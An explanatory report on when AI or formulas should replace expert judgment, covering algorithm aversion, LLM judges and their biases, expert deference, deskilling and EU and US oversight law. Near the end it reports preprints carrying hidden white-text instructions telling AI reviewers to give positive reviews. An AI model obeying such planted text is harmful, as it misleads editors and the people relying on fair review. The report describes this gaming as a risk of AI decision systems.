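Always following the advice is the better of the two policies in ordinary use but a terrible one in the test. Doctors who bring their normal habits to the test will seem badly biased unless the researchers tell them how often the advice is wrong. The test still shows what happens when the AI fails, which a hospital needs to know, but it doesn't show that doctors should trust the AI less overall.

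### When is it really a mistake?

To call someone biased, researchers need to know what that person should have done. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) reviewed 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions fell short in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

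A participant needs to know roughly how likely the possible outcomes are, what the AI's output indicates about them, and how the researchers will score each choice. Hullman and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing a forecast. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and carrying the umbrella counts as a loss of one unit. If getting wet counts as a loss of five units, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 1.5, so taking it is right even if the day turns out dry. If getting wet counts as a loss of only two units, the expected loss is 0.6 and leaving it is right. An experimenter who never states the loss from getting wet can't call either choice a mistake.

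Researchers also define appropriate reliance in different ways. Hullman's team found studies that defined it as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, as trusting it more when it is right, and as going with whichever is likely to be better, the human or the AI. Meeting the first definition may require knowledge people don't have. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer has no other information. The reviewer can't do better than accept every answer, but under this definition they relied on the AI too much in 100 cases.

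A fairer definition is that people rely on an AI appropriately when they give its answers the weight that leads to the best expected result for their own aims, given what they could know at the time. Some of Dietvorst's participants clearly failed this test. They had seen the model beat them and the payment rule was explicit, so betting on themselves was a mistake if they wanted the money. Participants who had seen only the model's errors are harder to judge, because they had no record of their own errors for comparison.

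A person's aims can also make the less accurate forecaster the better choice. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, further research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggests that people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. For example, an algorithm might always be off by 10 points, while an expert is exactly right a third of the time and off by 25 points otherwise. The expert's average error is larger, about 17 points. But if only forecasts within five points are useful, the expert is more useful because the algorithm never comes that close. For a treatment dose, where a large error could kill, the algorithm would be the better choice.

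*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), by Sunstein and Gaffe, lists several reasons why people turn algorithms down. Only some of them involve a mistake about accuracy:

- Agency and control. Wanting to make one's own decisions is a reasonable aim for a patient choosing a treatment. It is a weaker reason for a doctor choosing on a patient's behalf.
- Moral or emotional qualms. These concern who ought to decide, so evidence about accuracy can't refute them.
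- A belief in unique human skills. Researchers can test this, using the methods for detecting residual expertise. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but in the lens model studies, learning the outcome of each case did not help.
- Different reactions to human and algorithmic failure. If a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever makes it, judging the algorithm's more harshly is a mistake. One exception is that an algorithm can repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it.
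- Loss aversion, which means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. A hospital that switches to a more accurate system will get some cases wrong that its doctors would have got right. Counting those patients for more than the larger number who benefit is hard to defend.

In a broken-leg case, even someone who cares only about accuracy can have good reason to reject an algorithm that is better on average, if they are usually right about such cases.

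### What preferences do predict

None of these experiments shows whether an algorithm is accurate. People's preferences don't change its accuracy, but they do affect how accurate an institution's decisions will be if its staff can ignore the algorithm.

Suppose an AI is right on 85% of cases and the experts on 70%. If the experts must take the AI's answers unchanged or not at all, and 32% take them, as in Dietvorst's first adjustment study, the institution gets about 75% of cases right. If they may adjust the answers slightly, 76% of them use the AI, and their adjustments lower its accuracy to 83%, the institution gets about 80% right. Allowing adjustments gives better overall results unless they lower the AI's accuracy by almost nine points.

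If the institution can apply the AI's answers directly, its accuracy is 85% whatever the experts prefer. A test of the AI alone is therefore a good guide for an institution that will let the AI decide, but a poor one where each doctor chooses whether to look at its answers. The adoption rates in the example come from paid participants predicting test scores in a university laboratory, and a hospital's own staff may behave differently. Before relying on an optional system, a hospital should measure how often its staff follow the advice and whether they are right when they don't. It should measure again after staff have seen the system make a few mistakes, because many of Dietvorst's participants abandoned theirs at that point.

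## When can AI judges replace human raters in training and testing AI?

AI developers also need to assess how good their models' answers are. To train a chatbot, a company typically collects judgments about which of two answers is better and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. To test it, graders check its answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Human raters are slow and specialists are expensive, so large language models, called LLM judges, now do much of this work.

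Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric criteria for *PRBench*, a test of AI models on law and finance. Grading 20 models three times each takes about 1.2 million yes-or-no judgments. At one minute per judgment, an expert would need almost ten years of full-time work, so the realistic alternative to an LLM judge is often a much smaller test.

A judge's mistakes usually do more damage in training than in testing. In testing, they make a score too high or too low. In training, the developer adjusts the model to score higher with the judge, so the model learns whatever mistakes the judge rewards. Yet many users do little to check their judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Of these, 13 validated the judge with no human expert, and 21 used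 one to four experts.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether an LLM can replace human raters. The method needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 rated items.

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how well the LLM agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the excluded rater agrees with them.
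2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the excluded rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's share, because the LLM is cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than the rater's reduced share.
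5. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter significance threshold because each extra test is another chance of a lucky win. With three raters, the LLM needs p-values below about 0.018 against two of them or 0.027 against all three.
6. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the LLM agrees with the other raters better than the excluded rater does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. The LLM then does at least as well as the rater on 85% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the LLM on 90%. With the expert margin of 20 points, the LLM has to beat 70%, and 85% is significantly higher (p ≈ 0.002). With the crowd-worker margin of 10 points, it has to beat 80%, and 85% is not significantly higher (p ≈ 0.16). So with the expert margin, the LLM can win while agreeing with the others slightly less often than the person it would replace.

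Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews and photographs of skin lesions. At least one model passed on nine of the ten. On skin lesions, the models did well on color but poorly on shape. The results depended largely on the margin, with almost every model passing on almost every dataset above 0.3 and almost every model failing below 0.05.

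The suggested margins are widest for experts because experts cost the most. This is awkward in medicine or law, where mistakes are also the most harmful. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, including one based on how serious mistakes would be, and a hospital should probably set its margin on that basis.

The test also can't show that a judge is better than the raters, because it scores a judge by its agreement with them. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test copies the majority vote. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 items but are wrong on 25. An LLM that is right every time would have a share of 75% against their 100%, and would fail even with the expert margin. To show that a judge is better than people, researchers need correct answers that don't come from the raters. Calderon and colleagues describe a version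 of the test for this purpose, with the margin set to zero.

### How judges compare with two experts

As in essay scoring, a judge's agreement with experts should be compared with how well the experts agree with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded answers that physicians had already graded. The first five rows below show the best of the three models on each task. The German figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). The next two rows use HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and come from *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026). The last row comes from *PRBench*.

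| What the judge graded | Measure | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups of teaching cases | Agreement | 82% | 77% |
| Diagnoses of emergency patients | Agreement | 91% | 88% |
| Unreleased diagnostic cases | Agreement | 68% | 67% |
| Diagnoses of published case conferences | Agreement | 87% | 92% |
| Management cases | Agreement | 84% | 95% |
| Short answers to German medical questions | Kappa | 0.69 | 0.71 |
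| HealthBench, 29,511 judgments | F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Law and finance criteria, 101 tasks | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Kappa, which is also used in essay scoring, corrects for chance agreement, and the F1 score used here weights "met" and "not met" equally. By these measures, the best AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other on most tasks. The main exceptions are case conferences and management cases.

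The first five rows overstate how well the judges perform because each shows only the model that did best. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the unreleased diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28% to 30%. A developer who picked a model without checking could have ended up with a very poor judge.

AI judges probably do well in law and finance because professionals have already done the hardest part by writing specific criteria, and the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets them. Judging the quality of legal reasoning is harder. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLM judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 human-rights court documents, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

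Average agreement also hides errors that mostly go in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians and four LLM judges decide whether each of 50 medical answers was appropriate. One clinician approved 52% and the other 70%, while all four judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more than the stricter clinician. A hospital that needs a cautious safety check shouldn't use a judge that matches the more lenient clinician.

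AI judges also rarely flag cases as beyond their ability. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians could decline to grade answers outside their expertise, and did so more often on harder questions. Seven of the nine LLM judges each declined in at most 0.51% of cases.

### Favoring the first answer, the longer answer or their own

Some AI judges favor one of two answers because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. A judge without this bias would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, and 13 of the 21 judges were within five points. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points. The most biased judge, Qwen 3 8B, was off by 19, so it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

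Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time, so a developer who tested only its consistency would have thought it was an excellent judge. Developers can correct for the bias by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

The evidence is less clear on whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions and switched off the models' reasoning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. A developer should test for length bias by padding some answers with filler and checking whether their scores rise.

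Some judges also favor their own answers. Four of the five models that Philipp and colleagues tested rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so strongly that its ranking of the AI tools correlated negatively (−0.2) with the specialists' ranking. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their three judges, so the problem depends on the model and the task.

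### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI judge may approve its own answers because they match the style it favors, or because it makes the same factual mistakes when judging as when answering. The second problem is harder to fix because it also affects judges made by other companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

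Suppose a judge grades two models by checking whether their answers match its own, and it would get 800 of 1,000 such questions right. Some questions are hard for every model, so in the table the judge also misses 140 of the 300 questions that the weaker model misses, and 70 of the 100 that the stronger model misses. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

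| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Really right | 700 | 900 |
| Right answers the judge approves | 640 | 770 |
| Wrong answers the judge approves | 84 | 42 |
| Score from the judge | 724 | 812 |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the stronger model's lead from 200 questions to 88. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges further inflated the scores of models from their own provider. Training the weaker model on these verdicts would reward it for 84 wrong answers and penalize it for 60 right ones.

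Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten small judges in their panel had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at about 92% each, but their correlation was 0.56, so a panel of the three was worth only 1.4 independent judges.

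Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Judges that are wrong on only 8% of items would appear to fail together wherever a label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the result for the small judges, but those judges are wrong far more often, so bad labels would account for a smaller share of their errors. The true correlation among the best judges could be lower than 0.56.

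### Checking the judge

One remedy is to audit the judge on cases with verifiable answers, because agreement with human preferences can hide large differences in accuracy. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o matched human experts' preferences 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 85% of the time. On 350 items with objectively correct answers, however, GPT-4o was right on 67% and Claude on 96%.

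The audit should cover every model the judge will grade, as Kim and colleagues advise. In the invented example, the judge approves 28% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 42% of the stronger model's. If a developer corrected the stronger model's score using the judge's error rates on the weaker one, they would estimate its accuracy at 84%, when it is 90%.

Using a judge from another model family guards against self-preference. *JHealthBench-L* reports a second judge's ranking whenever the main judge and the model it grades have the same developer. But judges from different families can still share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as similar as those of three Gemini models. The leading models' errors had much less in common with those of small open models. On one dataset, adding five small judges to six leading ones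 raised the panel's independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small judges are much less accurate.

Developers can also send experts the cases on which judges disagree. This uses expert time well but misses the errors that judges share. For example, if two judges are each wrong on 8% of 1,000 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, they disagree on about 64 comparisons, which experts can review and correct. But the judges agree on the wrong answer in about 48 others, compared with about 6 if their errors were independent. As in comparisons of an AI with an expert, reviewers therefore also need a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. A sample of 200 would contain about ten of these shared errors,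 enough to estimate roughly how common they are.

Expert grades can also be used to train a better judge. Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. On the unreleased diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, well above GPT-5 and Claude but below Gemini. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. Hospitals can run the model on their own computers, without sending patient records to an AI company.

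Such a judge also inherits the flaws in the physicians' rubrics. Buckley's team used their judge to grade GPT-5 on the management cases where o1-preview had far outscored doctors, but showed GPT-5 only the opening words of each case. On four of the five questions, it scored at least 80% of the maximum after seeing about 40 words, and on three of those after fewer than ten. The questions may have given away key details, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. Closer agreement between the judge and the physicians wouldn't fix that, because the physicians used the same rubrics.

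## What besides accuracy should decide?

Even if a hospital knows that an AI is more accurate than its doctors, and that having a doctor check the answers doesn't help, it still has to decide whether the AI should have the final say. Some psychologists think accuracy settles that question too. Critics reply that people are also owed reasons, a hearing and someone who is accountable for the decision. Relying on one system everywhere can also cause problems that don't show up in tests on individual cases.

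### Is it wrong to use the less accurate method?

Parole boards, admissions committees and psychiatric teams make thousands of predictions a day that affect people's freedom and careers. Grove and Meehl write that knowingly using the less accurate of two methods for these predictions is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They also answer the complaint that formulas treat people as objects. Caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, they argue, so a professional who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using that person for the professional's own comfort, and a doctor can still be kind when explaining what a formula predicted.

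Some advocates of statistical prediction put the burden of proof on the expert. If 20 studies each test five clinicians, and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be an exception is claiming to be in the top 1% or 2%, and needs a track record to show it. Dawes goes further in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, arguing that where a well-tested rule predicts better than professionals do, they should use it and stay out of the prediction entirely. Schwab (2006), in *Improving clinical decision making by excising the physician's judgment*, makes the same case for medicine.

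The argument for using whichever method is more accurate works best when accuracy benefits the person assessed, as it usually does in medicine. Parole is a harder case. Suppose a board releases 100 men who reoffend and keeps 50 harmless men in prison, while a formula would release 40 men who reoffend and keep 80 harmless men in prison. The formula makes 120 mistakes instead of 150, but it keeps 30 more harmless men in prison. The public may reasonably prefer the formula, but the board can't justify it to those 30 men as being for their own good.

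Recht objects that the people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. Although there is no average over many games, anyone who wants to live picks the revolver with one bullet. Likewise, a patient should distrust a doctor who, because "you are unique", won't say how many people die in an operation.

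For someone with no other information, the method with the better average seems to be the better choice for prediction. But a person belongs to many groups, and each has its own average. Grove and Meehl use the example of the chance that Meehl, at age 75, would die within a year. Damage to a heart valve raises that chance, and a daily five-mile walk lowers it. So a person can fairly complain that a formula left out something important about them, and this is a good reason to let people add facts before the decision.

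### Do human decisions supply reasons, a hearing and someone answerable?

Human decisions often come with weaker reasons than people expect. Recht describes clinical judgments as decisions that clinicians "can't cleanly explain", which is why they are hard to turn into a formula. The Texas magistrates who ruled inconsistently on similar cases could presumably have given a reason each time, but those reasons can't have fully explained the rulings. By contrast, a prisoner scored by Burgess's formula could have seen which of the 21 factors counted against him.

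Modern AI lacks this advantage. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which can make it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring. If a simple sum of points does nearly as well as a complex model, the sum is the better choice for anyone who thinks people are owed reasons, but this option doesn't exist for reading scans.

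Human review also often gives people little chance to be heard. Angelova's bail judges usually decided before the hearing began, and most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan. Experts' predictions also tend to compare less well with a formula's when the experts have interviewed the person. An institution can get most of the benefit by using the hearing to collect and correct facts, then letting the formula combine them. This doesn't satisfy people who think that being heard by the person who decides matters in itself, and accuracy studies can't show that they are wrong.

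A named human decision-maker doesn't guarantee accountability. In Illinois, named officials decided on parole, and some of them sold it. Putting a person next to an AI can weaken accountability by giving the institution someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. It would be better to hold responsible the institution that chose the system, but the law is not well prepared for this. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

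Reasons, hearings and accountability are good demands to make of any system, but they aren't strong arguments for keeping experts who don't provide them. The better argument for human review is discretion. A judge can see that a rule's aim doesn't fit a case, such as when jailing a mother would harm her children more than her missed court date would harm anyone. A formula can include such concerns only if somebody thought of them in advance.

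### When should an expert defer to an AI?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers what a professional should believe when a more reliable AI disagrees with them. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the AI's verdict should replace the professional's own reasons. The argument for it is that if the AI has a better track record than the professional, mixing in the professional's opinion can only reduce accuracy.

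Lange rejects this view for three reasons. An AI's success may convince users that it has already considered everything they know. People who get all their information through AI may be unable to notice when it misleads them. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favor of an unexplained verdict has nothing left to base the belief on. Lange's alternative is to treat the AI's verdict as one reason among others, though usually a strong one. Users should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference if:

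- the question is outside the area in which the AI was validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange's view differs less from preemptionism than it seems. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, they disagree on 300, and the AI is right about 225 of those. A doctor who gives both opinions their proper weight will side with the AI every time, as a preemptionist would. The two views lead to different decisions only when the doctor can identify the cases on which their own judgment is unusually reliable. If the doctor is right on 95% of a certain type of case and the AI is still right on 90%, the doctor will be right in about 68% of their disagreements.

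The evidence suggests that people are bad at picking out these cases. Grove and Meehl argue that this follows from the old comparisons, since an expert who is less accurate overall than a formula must be wrong in most of their disagreements. In studies where the two tied, the expert was right in about half of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl admit that this argument lumps together real broken-leg cases and plain inconsistency, so experts who overrode a formula only for clear exceptions might still improve on it. They knew of no study that separated the two. Angelova's bail judges did not do well when they overruled the algorithm.

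Lange's first three conditions are safer because an institution can check them without relying on anyone's confidence in a particular case. The fourth, which lets the baseball fan ignore the standings, needs a record of how often such exceptions turned out to be right. Lange's paper is philosophical and has no data on this. Dawes would drop the fourth condition for psychologists because he thinks mixing a validated rule with personal judgment isn't justified in that field.

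### Losing the skill

Lange also argues that weighing the AI's verdict against one's own reasons keeps experts in practice. A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* gives some reason to doubt this. Four Polish centers introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the exam. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at these centers in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

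| Colonoscopies | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the centers introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the centers introduced it | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the centers introduced it | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI caused it, having doctors make the final decision didn't protect their skill. But the bottom row shows that doctors found fewer adenomas after the change even when they had the AI's help, which suggests that something else changed too. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it can't separate these causes.

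Even a real loss of skill isn't always a reason to keep experts working unaided. If the AI is always available and better than doctors, patients lose nothing when doctors get worse at working without it. The loss matters when the system fails, or when experts are needed to check whether the AI has become less accurate.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, practically nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model, they all reject the same 100 people. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so no employer would find the problem by testing its own accuracy.

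Buying from different companies helps only partly, since their models often make the same mistakes. Models can also be used on a very large scale. Obermeyer's study of racial bias cites industry estimates that health systems apply tools like the one it examined to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

A shared mistake is also easier to find and fix. Obermeyer's team could measure one algorithm's bias and show how to reduce it, whereas correcting thousands of doctors would take years. Variety among human reviewers helps only people who get a second try, such as a job applicant who can go to another manager after a rejection. It doesn't help a defendant, who gets whichever magistrate is on duty.

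### Learning to game the rule

Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households could get social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores began to bunch just on the eligible side of the cut-off at about the time local officials received the scoring formula and so learned what to write down to make a household eligible.

AI that reads text can be gamed in new ways. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research preprints containing instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review, hidden from human reviewers by methods such as white text on a white background.

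A test run before a system is introduced can overstate its accuracy, because the people in the test had no reason to game it. Keeping the rule secret makes gaming harder but prevents people from learning the reasons for their scores. Using only facts that people can't change, as Burgess mostly did, leaves them no way to improve their scores. People can also game human judgment with flattery, coaching or, as in Illinois, bribes. But a trick that fools a widely used model works wherever that model is used, while fooling one official doesn't fool the others.

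### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main rule on human oversight, doesn't apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding their output and stopping them. Amendments in 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

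Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to look at every case. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* puts it, a human has to be able to override the system but need not be present. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

EU data protection law, which already applies, is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit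 agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so adding a person who only passes the score along may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on changing the GDPR, but they still have to negotiate with Parliament, so the current text still applies.

The United States has no general equivalent, but some rules cover particular decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit the right to know the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A California law in force since 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires a physician or other qualified professional to make that decision.

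| Rule | Must a person decide? | Must anyone show that human oversight works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | No, but a person must be able to override | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | No |
| California health insurance law | Yes, for denials of care | No, though insurers must periodically review the AI's performance |

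Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence, because overseeing a system "effectively" could mean actually catching its mistakes. Much depends on the technical standards that will define the term. European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

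Compliance is easy to assess with a checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, proposes confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps a record of its decisions. A system would pass both checks even if its reviewer approved everything. Similarly, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes in its discussion of the GDPR that a well-run system in which people monitor the AI and step in when needed may protect people better than a person who rubber-stamps every case.

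Langer and colleagues describe a more demanding test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers measure whether the overseers notice and accurately correct its errors. They acknowledge that the test is expensive, that results from one workplace may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it when the software or staff change.
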